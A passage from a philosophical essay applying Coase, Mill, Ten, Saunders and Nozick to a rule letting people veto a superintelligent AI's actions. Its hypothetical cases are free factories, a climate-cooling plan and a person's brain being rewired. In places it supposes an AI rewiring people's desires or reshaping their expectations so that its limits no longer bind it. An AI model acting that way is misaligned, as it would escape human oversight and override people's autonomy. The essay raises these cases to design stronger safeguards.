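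This problem doesn't arise when people can veto only actions, because the AI can satisfy every veto by doing nothing. If 0 stands for doing nothing in the earlier notation, then under the do-nothing baseline E_i(0) is empty for every person i, so nobody can veto 0 and the AI always has a permitted option. None of the other baselines guarantees this. If people could veto omissions under the entitlement baseline, the AI in the table would break the rule whatever it did about the climate. The Ugandan could forbid the cooling, which leaves her with six tonnes, and the coastal farmer could forbid the AI to leave the climate alone, which leaves him with three.

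There is a good practical case for excluding omissions, but then people whom the AI could easily save would have no say in whether it saves them. Svoboda and Irvine raise a similar problem about a plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The plan wouldn't stop carbon dioxide from making the sea more acidic, so people who depend on coral reefs would still suffer that harm. Whether they have a complaint against the planners seems to depend on whether allowing harm is different from doing it.

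### Does the difference matter to the victim?

In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Carlsmith doubts that the difference between killing and letting die is important in itself. In his example, Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital quickly. In one version, she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die unless she stops to help. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get through only by running him over. Most people think Maria may drive past him at the roadside but must not run him over, even though she will die if she stops. Yet Wilfred loses his life and the people he loves either way, and that loss is what he minds. He would give up nothing to be left to die instead of being killed. Carlsmith therefore asks why Maria should have to die for a difference that means nothing to Wilfred.

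One might reply that Wilfred should care whether somebody caused the avalanche that kills him or only allowed it. Carlsmith answers that you would do Wilfred no favours by spending money to make sure that any avalanche that crushed him was allowed rather than caused, and that you would do better to give the money to his children. Saying that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged doesn't help, because it assumes that killing him wrongs him more than letting him die, which is the point at issue. One could also hold that people simply have a stronger right against being killed than against being left to die, whether or not the difference matters to them. Carlsmith finds this view of morality alienating, though he admits that it may fit our intuitions best.

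He doesn't conclude that we should drop the distinction, which may still be useful because it divides up responsibility and makes people easier to trust. Some of these practical reasons are weaker for a superintelligence. A person who had to prevent every preventable death would have no time for a life of their own, but an AI has no such life to protect. A reader commenting on the essay points out that if you don't help someone, somebody else still might. That is less likely if the AI is the only one with the cure. Other reasons are stronger for a superintelligence. An AI that had to answer for everything it allowed would have grounds to intervene everywhere, and the purpose of the veto is to limit its interventions.

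Carlsmith's argument also seems weaker when the harm isn't death. Dave may not mind much if he gradually loses interest in cracking his knuckles as he gets older, but he could reasonably mind if the AI rewired his brain to the same effect, because he cares about who decides what he is like as well as about the result. Carlsmith accepts that the objection would fail if victims did have a stronger interest in not having harm done to them. An interest in controlling one's own body and mind might qualify. It gives Dave a reason to veto the rewiring, but it gives a farmer much less reason to veto a change in the rain.

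### The harm that a veto does

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that harm is reciprocal. A factory's smoke harms its neighbours, but stopping the smoke harms the factory's owner. Coase therefore thought economists should ask which of them may harm the other, instead of asking how to restrain the factory, as they usually had. He gave the example of a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Patients lose some of the doctor's care if the machines run, and customers lose some sweets if they stop.

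Protecting one side can also be wasteful. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a filter costs $90 a year, and the neighbours could avoid the damage by moving away for $40. A tax equal to the damage would make the factory's owner buy the filter, although moving would be $50 cheaper. Giving the neighbours a veto could also make the owner buy the filter, or close the factory, unless the two sides negotiated the cheaper solution.

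Coase concluded that the cost of exercising a right is the loss that it causes elsewhere, and this applies directly to the self-regarding veto. If the Canadian farmer blocks the cooling plan to save two tonnes per hectare, the farmer on the coast gets three tonnes instead of seven, and everyone who would have been cooler stays hot. If Harding and colleagues' central estimate is right, more than 400,000 people a year die who would otherwise have lived. The Canadian has a veto because the plan would affect him, but by the same comparison his refusal affects far more people, so it has externalities, as factory smoke does. Unanimity, which Buchanan and Tullock credited with eliminating externalities, leaves those that come from refusing consent and eliminates only those that come from acting without it.

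The rule lets people veto the AI's actions but not each other's vetoes. If people harmed by a veto could veto it, the first objector would want to veto theirs in turn, and the AI would be no closer to a decision. Restricting the rule to the AI's actions avoids this and is consistent, but it favours whatever happens when the AI does nothing.

A veto can be justified even if it harms others, which limits Coase's point. A mugger is worse off when his victim keeps her wallet, but nobody thinks her refusal wrongs him. Likewise, a patient who refuses treatment may keep her employer waiting, but the decision is still hers. Still, "this would harm me" can't be enough to justify a veto, because the people on the other side can often say the same.

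### Does a veto only preserve what people had?

A defender of the veto could reply that a refusal takes nothing from anyone and only stops the AI from giving people something new. This reply works fairly well for the free factories. If a baker blocks them, the town misses a large benefit and goes on paying for bread, but nobody is poorer than before.

The reply doesn't work for the cooling plan, because the climate won't stay as it is. If the Canadian refuses, the sea will cover the coastal farmer's fields. The defender might say that the warming does this, not the Canadian, but the Canadian has stopped someone else from helping, which is more than failing to help. Carlsmith mentions a case that Jeff McMahan discussed, in which your financial adviser is about to make a life-saving donation on your behalf by mistake, and you ring to cancel it. It is hard to say whether you kill the person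 or let them die, even though the money is yours. The Canadian's refusal is like cancelling someone else's donation, which looks more like doing harm, although he might still be justified if the rescue would harm him enough.

What people already have may also be a windfall. Bunzl imagines a vaccine that makes a few people ill and slightly weakens the immunity of some others, who were naturally better protected than the vaccine would make them. Both groups lose something, but he thinks few of us would compensate the second. He concludes that the Ugandans deserve compensation and the Canadians do not, even though their losses are equal. His reason is not that the Canadians did nothing to earn their gain, since people keep many things they got by luck, including the prizes of a fair lottery.

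Time also matters. If I cut down a tree and you get a view of the sea, you can hardly complain when I plant another a week later. You have a better case if you bought the house years after I cut the tree down and paid extra for the view. Bunzl therefore suggests warning people who gain from the warming, like the Canadians, that they may lose those gains, so that they don't come to rely on them. That seems fair when the warning is about one plan. But if a warning is enough to remove a person's veto, an AI could announce early on that it might one day change anything, and then nobody could safely rely on what they had.

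## Harm to interests: Mill's answer

Whatever the baseline, almost any large action leaves almost everyone a little above or below it. One way to shorten the list of people with a veto is to count only harms. The best-known political principle based on harm is John Stuart Mill's. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) held that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him, though others may warn him or argue with him.

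Mill based this on utility, roughly the general happiness, rather than on abstract rights. He took utility as the final test in ethics, but in a broad sense, based on the permanent interests of beings who can improve. He left each person in charge of self-regarding conduct, which either affects only that person "directly, and in the first instance" or affects others only with their free and undeceived consent.

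In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society has jurisdiction over conduct once it harms other people's interests, and that whether interfering would promote the general welfare then becomes "open to discussion". If nobody else's interests are at stake, the question does not arise. On this view, the patient's brother may beg her to refuse the treatment but may not stop her from having it. He still loses sleep over it, and Mill's critics have long asked why that doesn't count as harm to his interests.

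### Nobody is isolated

Mill stated the objection himself. A man who wastes his money hurts the people he supports. If he ruins his health, he becomes a burden on them and less use to everyone else, and even a vice that hurts nobody directly may set a bad example. Gray (1979) reports in *Mill* that the jurist James Fitzjames Stephen later compared sorting acts into self-regarding and other-regarding ones to sorting them into acts that happen in time and acts that happen in space, when every act happens in both. *Mill on Self-Regarding Actions* (1968) tried to rescue the idea of self-regarding conduct, though it said that by the 1960s the idea looked completely discredited.

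Mill admitted that the damage people do to themselves may seriously affect those close to them and, to a smaller degree, society at large, so he can't have meant that self-regarding conduct affects no one else. In his view, conduct stops being private when it breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody, or causes definite damage or a definite risk of damage to others. If a man drinks away the money he owes, society may punish him for failing his creditors but not for drinking, and he would be just as guilty if he had put their money into a sound investment. A police officer may get drunk at home but not on duty. Mill thought society could bear the inconvenience of vaguer losses, such as the work a healthier man might have done, for the sake of freedom.

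Mill's answer rules out most complaints about the medical treatment. The patient has no obligation to die early to save her pension fund money, and she has promised nothing to the stranger waiting for the bed. But the veto is a check on the AI, so the AI's obligations are the ones that matter. Mill's examples rely on obligations that come from debts, families and jobs, and it is unclear what a sovereign AI owes a farmer it has never dealt with.

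### Which effects are effects on interests?

On the oldest reading of Mill, self-regarding acts don't affect other people against their wishes. C. L. Ten discusses this reading and its rivals in a chapter of *Mill on Liberty* (1980), which The Victorian Web hosts as *The Traditional Interpretation*. Only trivial acts meet this standard. Ten cites Robert Paul Wolff's remark that a Catholic neighbour may cause a devout Calvinist as much pain as a punch in the face. Mill's disciple John Morley proposed ignoring remote effects and the good that people fail to do while busy with something else. But the Calvinist's pain is immediate and comes from something his neighbour does. The reading also contradicts Mill's own admission that self-regarding acts can affect other people. If a protected domain followed this reading, it would include every unwelcome effect, and nearly everyone could veto nearly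 everything.

In 1960 J. C. Rees distinguished affecting people from affecting their interests. An unusually sensitive man may suffer from almost anything his neighbours do, but Rees thought that something counts as an interest only if a society's standards treat it as important. Interests in his sense also depend on how people can legitimately expect one another to behave. Mill's text gives Rees some support, since Mill wrote that certain interests "ought to be considered as rights".

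Richard Wollheim objected that this makes Mill's principle conservative, because liberty can grow only after customs have changed, and relative, because its extent differs from one society to the next. Mill wanted to protect individuals from the majority's opinions, but Rees lets those opinions fix the boundary. Gray imagines a puritan who claims an interest in the moral environment in which his children live. If most people around him are puritans too, Rees's test seems to support him. By the same test, the brother could veto his sister's treatment in a sufficiently devout country. A superintelligence might also be able to change what people expect. If it persuaded everyone that nobody can reasonably expect privacy, privacy would drop out of the protected domain without the AI breaking any rule.

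Ten also doubts that Mill distinguished effects from interests as Rees did, since Mill switches freely between what "affects", "concerns" and "interests" other people. But he thinks Rees established that Mill was distinguishing between kinds of effects on others, not between actions that affect others and actions that don't.

Ted Honderich tried to make the principle independent of custom. On his reading, the interests that count are those that people ought to have, as determined by the principle of utility. Ten objects that the principle of liberty then adds nothing to the principle of utility. Honderich himself had explored this objection, which is much like Petersen's objection to the harm principle. Ten thinks the principle of liberty should resemble the rule that people keep their promises, which utility may justify but which anyone can state without mentioning utility. In *Power to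 Clarity*, Honderich (2007) was harsher about Mill, writing that he had no adequate definition of harm and that his principle of utility could not supply one. Honderich suspected that a more clear-headed Mill would have had to define harm by the conventions of 1859, which Mill could not have accepted.

The same circularity would be a serious flaw in a veto, because the AI would probably do the calculating. If people could object only on behalf of interests that the AI approved case by case, they could never stop it from doing what it judged best. General rules would be safer, as long as the AI had to obey them even when breaking them would do more good.

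### Leaving out dislike and disapproval

*Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, another chapter of Ten's book, available on The Victorian Web, examines R. M. Hare's view that to harm people is to frustrate their desires. On that definition, a Jew who goes quietly about his business harms any Nazi who wants him dead. Hare was confident that in real life the fanatics' desires would never outweigh those of their victims. Ten doubts that this would always hold for minorities who face milder prejudice. A veto doesn't weigh desires against each other, so on Hare's definition a single fanatic could block anything he wanted not to happen.

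Mill rejected this idea of harm. He compared the bigot who feels injured by other people's worship to a thief who wants someone's purse. We don't weigh the thief's desire to take the purse against the owner's desire to keep it. Ten therefore reads Mill as excluding any effect that arises only because people dislike an act or think it wrong. On this reading, such effects don't count as harms, so they need not be weighed against the value of freedom.

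The main objection is that the suffering is real. Ten considers Sabbatarians who are so distressed by Sunday entertainments that they become physically ill. Their unusual sensitivity may be to blame, but a utilitarian still has to count the illness, because they would be well if the theatres stayed shut. Wollheim argued that a utilitarian may ignore distress that depends on a belief that an act is wrong, since otherwise an act could become wrong just because enough people felt strongly that it was. Ten answers that most Sabbatarians are not utilitarians, so their distress exists before any utilitarian calculation and is one of the facts the calculation must include. He adds that Wollheim's view would, oddly, count the disgust of a man who can give no reason for it but not that of a man who can explain why he thinks the act immoral. Ten concludes that Mill's defence of liberty does not fit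 utilitarianism.

This inconsistency should trouble the designers of a veto less, because they need not be utilitarians. They could leave disapproval out of everyone's protected domain, which would resolve the cases of the brother and the neighbour who objects to Dave's ointment. Distaste alone would then no longer entitle anyone to stop a stranger's treatment, though private rights can still conflict with unanimous preferences, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970.

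The exclusion has a loophole. Suppose the stranger who waits an extra day for the hospital bed also thinks the treatment is sinful. If the wait counts as an effect on his interests, he can veto the treatment because he thinks it sinful and cite the wait as his reason. Ten argues that Mill restricted the reasons for interfering with people, not just the kinds of conduct that can be interfered with. Under a veto rule modelled on this, someone would have to check why people object. A superintelligence might be good at spotting pretexts, but if it did the checking, people would need it to approve their motives before they could stop it.

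### Consent in place of privacy

Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, argues that interpreters have concentrated on the wrong distinction. Mill should have said that society may interfere only to prevent harm to which the victim has not consented, whether the victim is the person acting or somebody else. Saunders thinks this explains some of Mill's own examples better. Mill allowed a passer-by to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time for a warning. The walker risks only himself, so on the usual reading the passer-by should leave him alone. On Saunders's reading, the passer-by may act because the walker doesn't know about the danger and so hasn't accepted it, but the walker may cross once he knows.

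Consent gives the right answer about the medical treatment without any theory of private conduct. But it would also put a superintelligence in many situations like Mill's unsafe bridge. The AI would nearly always know more about a risk than the person taking it, so it could constantly claim grounds for stopping people, if only for long enough to explain. Saunders suggests that informed consent requires knowing only what a reasonable and prudent person would want to know. That helps, but somebody still has to decide how much that is, even for everyday choices such as what to eat for lunch.

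Saunders offers two versions of his principle. The narrow one lets society prevent only harms, so a person may accept a harm but cannot insist on protection from an unwanted benefit. The wide one lets society prevent any effect on a person's interests that the person hasn't consented to. Saunders finds it puzzling that people should be able to decide which harms to accept but not which benefits. The wide version is the closest thing in this literature to the self-regarding veto, since it supports the man who refuses surgery even if it would save him.

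It is much less clear what should happen when several people share a benefit. Saunders suggests in a footnote that one person perhaps cannot refuse a benefit if doing so would deprive others who want it. His example is free discussion, which some people would rather do without. If that is right, the cooling plan's beneficiaries could refuse it only if all of them refused. This reverses the unanimity rule, because a single beneficiary who wanted the cooling could defeat everyone else's refusal. The suggestion concerns only benefits, so it does not settle what to do about a farmer who loses her rain. Saunders accepts that his principle still needs an account of people's interests, as Mill's did.

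### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Mill thought society could sometimes compel people to testify in court or to save a life, because people can cause harm by doing nothing. D. G. Brown objected that this stretches the word "cause". If somebody pushes a man into a river and I don't pull him out, I may deserve blame, but I did not drown him. So either Mill's principle covers only conduct that causes harm, which makes a duty to rescue hard to justify, or it permits any interference that prevents harm.

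H. J. McCloskey thought the second option would destroy the private sphere. His example is an angler who lets a man drown because the fish are biting well. Fishing is about as self-regarding as an activity can be, yet society could interfere with it. C. L. Ten replies that society would interrupt the fishing to save the man, which is no reason to ban fishing.

Mark Tunick revived the first option in 2024, arguing that only a principle limited to the immediate causes of harm explains why Mill opposed laws that subjected prostitutes, but not their clients, to medical examination. In reply, Saunders's *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* cites Mill's evidence to a Royal Commission in 1870. Mill said that if anyone had to be examined, it should be both sexes, or else the men rather than the women. He objected to singling out the women, but he did not rule out examining them. He also wanted the law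 to act against people who receive stolen goods, although they do not commit the thefts. This is good evidence against Tunick's version, but Saunders acknowledges that Mill might still have limited interference to people somewhere in the chain of causes.

A veto over actions fits the first option. Under the second, Ines would have a complaint when the AI withholds her cure, and society would have a reason to override the Canadian farmer's veto over the cooling plan, because the plan would prevent the sea from ruining the fields on the coast.

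Ten's reading of Mill would limit how much society could ask of the farmers who lose. He notes that in Mill's examples the rescuer gives up little and the victim is in grave danger. He infers that nobody should have to sacrifice more than each beneficiary would otherwise lose, and perhaps much less. In the earlier table of harvests, cooling reduces the Ugandan farmer's harvest by two tonnes per hectare and saves the coastal farmer four. Cooling therefore meets the first, weaker limit, even though it leaves the Ugandan farmer with the smallest harvest of the four.

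### Mill's principle turned round

Mill's principle and the self-regarding veto both protect individuals, but Mill's principle limits when society may stop an individual, while the veto defines when an individual may stop a ruler. The veto is closer to an older form of liberty described in *On Liberty*, in which subjects won immunities from their rulers or made the community's consent a condition of important acts of government. The veto, however, gives each person a separate power to refuse.

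Under Mill's principle, a broad definition of harm exposes people to more interference, because society has jurisdiction over more of their conduct. Under the veto, the same definition gives each person more protection from the AI, but also more power over everyone who wants the AI to act.

An AI could also follow Mill's principle directly, without a veto. It would then never compel competent adults for their own good, so it could not force surgery on the man who refuses it. But the principle applies only to compulsion and control. Shifting the rain or giving away bread doesn't compel anybody, so an AI could fully obey the principle and still do both without asking.

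Not all of Mill's reasons for leaving people alone apply equally well to a superintelligence. He thought the best argument against public interference in private life was that the public would probably interfere wrongly. He wrote that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. An AI that had studied Dave for years might predict what would make him happy better than Dave could. But Ten points out that Mill valued freedom as a part of individuality as well as a means to happiness, and that reason does not depend on the ruler's ignorance. Mill made an exception for children and for what he called "backward states of society", where he thought despotism could be legitimate if it aimed at improvement. His test was whether people could learn from conviction and persuasion. Most adults can, however clever their ruler is, so a superintelligence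 could not use this exception to justify ruling all of humanity.

A more important difference is that Mill thinks only harm to others can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. His examples in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* are crowded professions and competitive examinations, where the winner gains from other people's disappointment. Society gives the losers no right to protection from this suffering unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Under the veto rule, by contrast, once an action affects someone, nobody asks whether blocking it serves the general interest.

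Interpreters disagree about whether the losers suffer harm. Tunick thinks they don't, because the winner has violated none of their rights, while Saunders thinks they do, but that Mill considered the harm not worth preventing. The text favours Saunders, since Mill brings up competition to show that damage doesn't always justify interference. Saunders made the same argument in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*, a response to Richard Endörfer, who had criticised defenders of the harm principle for exempting losses that reach people through prices. According to Saunders, Mill exempted nothing; he called trade "a social act", within society's jurisdiction, and thought that leaving it free was usually better policy. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* (Kogelmann and Carroll, 2024) replies to Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson, who both find such losses morally troubling.

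Honderich complained that Mill's sense of harm seems to leave out economic activity that impoverishes families. If Saunders is right, Mill did count this as harm, but that may do little for families whom society decides not to protect.

Mill could use a broad idea of harm because he treated harm as only the start of the discussion. Since a veto ends the discussion, the designers have to settle in advance which harms count. They could follow Mill more closely by replacing the veto with a right to a hearing for people who suffer harm. That may be a reasonable way to govern, but somebody would then weigh the baker's loss against the town's gain, and she could lose.

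### The factories and the cooling plan

In the table, each reading is used as a definition of the protected domain. The baseline is doing nothing, and the baker and the farmers are assumed not to have consented.

| What counts | The baker and the free factories | The farmers and the cooling plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwelcome effect | Veto, shared with anyone who finds the factories upsetting | Veto, shared with anyone who dislikes the new weather |
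| Recognised interests (Rees) | No veto where custom accepts competition | Unclear, because custom has never had to deal with a planned climate |
| Interests that utility supports (Honderich) | Veto only if protecting trades like hers does more good than harm | Veto only if protecting harvests like theirs does more good than harm |
| Everything except dislike and disapproval (Ten's exclusion) | Veto, for her lost income | Veto, for their lost harvests |
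| Harm without consent (Saunders, narrow) | Veto | Veto for those who lose |
| Any effect on interests without consent (Saunders, wide) | Veto | Veto for those who lose and perhaps for those who gain |

Rees's test gives a clear answer about the baker only because people have settled views about competition, and those views change. Mill recalls that governments once thought it their duty to fix prices and regulate manufacture, and a baker then might well have had a recognised interest in keeping her trade. Nobody has comparable expectations about the weather, because nobody has ever been able to choose it. A superintelligence would often do things that no custom covers, and Rees's test is least helpful in those cases, which are also the ones where people most need it.

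Ten's exclusion denies a veto to critics who lose nothing themselves, which could greatly reduce the number of people who have one. But anyone who suffers a material loss keeps their veto, and the cooling plan could easily harm millions of farmers, so it would have little chance of escaping a veto.

If the designers therefore exclude losses from competition from the protected domain, they can cite Mill's reason that everyone gains when people pursue their aims without worrying about disappointed rivals. That reason is weaker for the free factories, because the AI isn't an entrepreneur who might be discouraged. Mill also argued that free trade keeps goods cheap and good because buyers can go elsewhere, which they couldn't do if the factories drove every other producer out of business. Mill could have reopened the question at that point, but a baker could not, because her losses would lie outside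 her protected domain.

Yet giving the baker a veto would restrict her neighbours' liberty in much the same way as a law that makes goods impossible to obtain. Mill objected to such laws because they restricted the buyer's liberty, and he thought a state that stopped people from buying wine might as well forbid them to drink it. Unlike the brother, though, the baker would be preventing a real loss to herself, so Mill's principle leaves her case open to discussion.

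### Who decides which interests count?

The designers might let people decide for themselves what harms their interests. Mill discussed a temperance campaigner who claimed a right to legislate whenever another person's social act invaded his "social rights". The campaigner argued that the drink trade violated these rights by causing disorder, creating misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and endangering his moral development. Mill called this principle monstrous because it gave everyone a right to perfect behavior from everyone else, as judged by the person claiming the right. A veto on these terms would bring back the unanimity rule, since anyone could block an action by claiming that it harmed them. If the AI decided instead, it would control the limits on its own actions.

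The remaining option is a list of interests drawn up in advance. Gray finds one in Mill's idea of permanent interests, which he takes to be security of person and property, and the liberty to choose how to live. Nearly everyone shares these interests, and they exclude a great deal. But the list leaves unclear whether a farmer's rain is part of her security. If security covers only her body and belongings, she may have no veto over the cooling plan, because nobody owns the rain. If it also covers a dependable living, she has a veto, but so does the baker. Protecting the farmer and not the baker requires a reason for treating their losses differently, and the word "security" doesn't provide one. A theory of rights, such as Nozick's, might.

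Tahzib suggests that philosophers should largely give up on intermediate concepts like harm and compare whole theories of justice directly. If the designers had such a theory, they could tell the AI to follow it, though they might still want vetoes in case the AI misapplied it. For example, a farmer may know that her family depends on a crop the AI has treated as replaceable. But she can veto the plan only if the designers have already included that crop among her protected interests.

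## Rights as boundaries: Nozick's answer

A farmer who loses her rain and a baker who loses her customers may end up equally poor. A theory of rights can still give a veto to one and not the other, because the veto depends on what somebody did to them, not on how much they lost. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictured a line around each person that encloses an area in moral space. An act that enters this area is a boundary crossing, which the person can permit by consenting. On this view, an action affects someone in the relevant way only if it crosses their boundary without consent.

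Nozick thought people have rights before any government or contract grants them. These rights are negative, meaning they limit what others may do to a person but do not oblige anyone to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he argued from the separateness of persons, the idea that each of us has only one life and that a benefit to someone else does not make up for a loss in it. He concluded that rights are side constraints, which nobody may violate even for a very good end. For instance, you may not kill Ana even if that is the only way to stop someone else from murdering three people.

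In the earlier notation, D_i then contains every crossing of i's boundary and nothing else. Many writers in this tradition locate the boundary by appeal to self-ownership, the view that people own their bodies much as they might own a house. Nozick himself seldom put it that way. Treating rights as boundaries suits the self-regarding veto well, because a side constraint blocks an action however much good it would do, unless the person consents. The man who refuses surgery can veto it because the body is his, even if the operation would save him.

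### The baker and her customers

The baker owns her oven, her flour and her labour, but not her customers or their money. When they collect free bread instead of buying hers, nobody crosses her boundary, so she has no veto over the free factories. Nozick held that an act may be forbidden only if it crosses somebody's boundary, and making others worse off is not enough. In another of his examples, rejected suitors have no say in whom a woman marries for the same reason. The patient has consented to the medical treatment, and it doesn't cross her brother's boundary or the pension fund's. It also doesn't wrong the stranger waiting for the bed, unless the hospital had promised it to him.

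Rees relied on custom to reach this answer about the baker, and Mill relied on an argument that everyone gains from free trade. Nozick needs neither, so his answer would be the same even if the factories ruined most of the world's producers. The AI would still have to build the factories without taking anyone's land or materials, and it might also have to leave enough for others. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher on whom Nozick drew, thought that a man who drinks from a river injures nobody because a whole river of the same water is left. This reasoning would not easily excuse an AI that had used up most of the world's iron ore, because little would be left for anyone else.

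A rich enough AI could also do great harm without crossing any boundaries. Nozick noticed that someone could trap an enemy by buying all the land around him, so that he couldn't leave home without trespassing. He didn't want his theory to depend on the victim being able to escape by helicopter, so he relied on a proviso about transfers and exchanges for such cases. If the AI could outbid everyone for everything, people would need that proviso at least as much as they needed their boundaries.

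### The particles that fall on everyone

Some of the particles that the AI releases to cool the planet will eventually land on people's skin, roofs and fields. If somebody else's dust crosses your boundary when it lands on your skin without your agreement, then you and about 8 billion other people each have a veto over the cooling plan.

The farmer who loses her harvest has a veto only because the dust falls on her. Losing the rain doesn't give her one, since nobody owns rain before it falls, and so moving it seems to cross no boundary. If the AI instead cooled the planet by the same amount with a mirror in space, she would lose the same harvest, but nothing would fall on anyone, so nobody would have a veto. She might still have one if people have a right to their usual share of rain or sunlight. But Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of what rights rest on, so it is hard to tell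 from his book whether people have such a right.

### The pollution objection

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, pointed out that people associate Lockean theories of rights with laissez-faire government, but that these theories look quite different when someone applies them to pollution. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, developed the objection with an imaginary pollutant. People release it when they drive cars, fly planes, mow lawns or make toasters. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year, in proportion to how much has landed on them, and even the worst itch is merely annoying. The objection goes like this:

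1. You own your skin, and this gives you a right that nobody irritate it without your permission.
2. Anyone who releases the pollutant so that it lands on you therefore crosses your boundary.
3. In Nozick's tradition, the strength of a right doesn't depend on how much harm the crossing does. Even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights.
4. It therefore takes as much benefit to others to justify making you itch as to justify taking your spare kidney.
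5. Most industry and transport would make a great many people itch.
6. So most industry and transport is forbidden, and perhaps most uses of fire.

Sobel chose an itch rather than trouble breathing because people who foul the air may be using up something that everyone shares, which is a different complaint from trespass. Dust that lands on your skin is more like a bullet, which crosses your boundary even though it travels through shared air.

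The libertarians Sobel criticises can't easily appeal to ordinary ideas of property to justify allowing a little dust. Sobel argues that those ideas also allow taxes that redistribute income, which these libertarians reject as a violation of rights.

The objection to a self-regarding veto is even simpler. Any crossing gives a person a veto, so nobody has to claim that an itch is as serious as the loss of a kidney. The rule restrains only the AI, so people could go on driving and lighting fires, but the AI could hardly run a power station or send out an ambulance. The baker also gets her veto back, because the free factories will give off some smoke or dust. Once a speck lands on her, she may block the factories for any reason, including the loss of her customers.

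The economist Murray Rothbard was an anarchist who thought that even a minimal state violates rights. In a 1970 essay that Sobel quotes, he wrote that the remedy for air pollution was simply to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air. This position is consistent, but Nozick rejected it because he thought that forbidding every polluting activity would exclude too much. He also said that a ban on all actions that put others at risk "would ill fit a picture of a free society".

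Sobel thinks Nozick relied on two ideas of liberty. In the first, you are free as long as nobody violates your rights, and a ban on pollution takes away no liberty because nobody had a right to pollute. In the second, you are free if you may do a wide range of things. Libertarians usually expect the two to go together. But if everyone is completely protected from everyone else's dust, there is very little that anyone may do.

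### Cross and compensate

Nozick looked for a way out by asking whether a boundary forbids people to cross it or only obliges them to pay if they do. According to cross and compensate, the AI may cross Ana's boundary without her prior consent if it pays her full compensation, which means enough to leave her no worse off than if it had not crossed. Let u(a, c) be how well off Ana is, in her own judgement, when the AI does a and pays her c. Then c is full compensation if

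u(a, c) ≥ u(0, 0),

where u(0, 0) is how well off she would be if the AI did nothing and paid nothing. Nozick assumed that victims take reasonable steps to limit their losses. He openly set aside the problem of someone who was already getting better or worse off, although, as the farmers in the earlier table show, a great deal can depend on it.

On Sobel's reading, Nozick allows someone to cross a boundary without prior consent when the benefits are large enough to compensate for the harm. For example, an airport may make more noise if its passengers would still want to fly after compensating the neighbours, which they should then do. Polluters could pay into a fund for everyone the dust falls on. This also explains why you may push a stranger out of the way of a bus and owe her nothing, since she will prefer being pushed to being hit.

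Nozick thought that payment was not always enough, partly because it divides the gains unfairly. Suppose the railway needs a corner of Ana's garden. The corner is worth $100,000 to the passengers, and the least Ana would accept for it is $20,000. Full compensation gives her $20,000, so the passengers keep the whole gain of $80,000. If they needed her consent first, she could bargain for a share. Sobel replies that paying her more would easily fix this.

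Nozick also worried about fear. If anyone may break your arm as long as they pay you afterwards, you may live in fear of it even if nobody ever does, and it isn't clear who should compensate you for that. Sobel replies that fear alone can't turn a permitted act into a violation. Libertarians think nobody has to pull you out of a well, and they don't think anyone owes you compensation for your fear of falling into one. But this comparison shows only that libertarians would be inconsistent if they counted fear. Designers who aren't libertarians could still count it, and people might well fear a superintelligence that could do anything to them and compensate them later.

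Nozick also worried that a system of compensated crossings uses people as means, because others can upset their plans at any time. Sobel thinks Nozick never explained why this counts as using someone if it leaves them no worse off. He concludes that Nozick had no good reason to limit cross and compensate, but also that the approach doesn't work.

Sobel argues in part that cross and compensate conflicts with Nozick's other claims. Nozick defines a property right as a right to decide what happens to a thing, and he complains that redistribution makes people part-owners of one another. If others may do things to your body without asking, as long as they pay, they seem to be part-owners of it too. Nozick also thinks that people deserve side constraints because they can plan their own lives, but cross and compensate lets others interrupt those plans if they pay. And if Ana has expressly said that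 no price would be enough, it seems wrong to go ahead just because we can foresee that she won't mind in the end.

The most serious objection to cross and compensate is that it doesn't solve the problem of the itch. Sobel imagines a very rich man, like the late Howard Hughes, who is terrified of contamination and indifferent to the benefits of industry. He won't accept any payment for dust in the air he breathes, so nobody can fully compensate him, and the dust remains forbidden. If even one person in a billion is like him, the AI will have to deal with about eight such people. Compensation may also be impossible for other reasons. Before modern transport, people who lit fires could not have reached everyone their smoke drifted over to pay them, and no payment can make up for a death caused by a pollutant.

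A superintelligence might be able to ask billions of people for consent at little cost, which would remove one of the main excuses for not asking. Sobel found it odd that Nozick sometimes lets the cost of asking decide whether consent is needed. If crossing someone's boundary without consent violates a right even when the person is compensated, the cost of asking doesn't make it permissible. If it doesn't violate a right, there is no need to ask, even when asking costs little.

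The AI might also be able to change what people want. Nozick asked in a footnote whether we should judge compensation by how the victim feels at the time of the act or at the time of payment, and noted that the later date would encourage boundary crossings, because victims recover with time. Suppose the AI rewires Dave so that he no longer enjoys cracking his knuckles. He may be content afterwards, and if we use the later date, the AI then owes him nothing. People's own judgement can therefore protect them from such an AI only if we use the judgement they made before it acted.

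### A veto or a payment

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, had already drawn the distinction Nozick needed. They separated who is entitled to something from how the law protects the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts, which they describe as giving the seller a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the thing by paying a price that a court or another public body sets, even if the holder protests that it was worth more to her. An entitlement can also be inalienable, which means the law forbids its sale even if both sides agree.

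Nozick's full compensation falls between a property rule and a liability rule. The AI doesn't need Ana's consent, but her own preferences still determine how much it owes her.

| Protection of Ana's garden | Can the AI take it without her consent? | What fixes the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | No | Ana's agreement |
| Nozick's full compensation | Yes, if it pays | Ana's preferences |
| Liability rule | Yes, if it pays | A public body's valuation |
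| Inalienability | No, and she may not sell it | There is no price |

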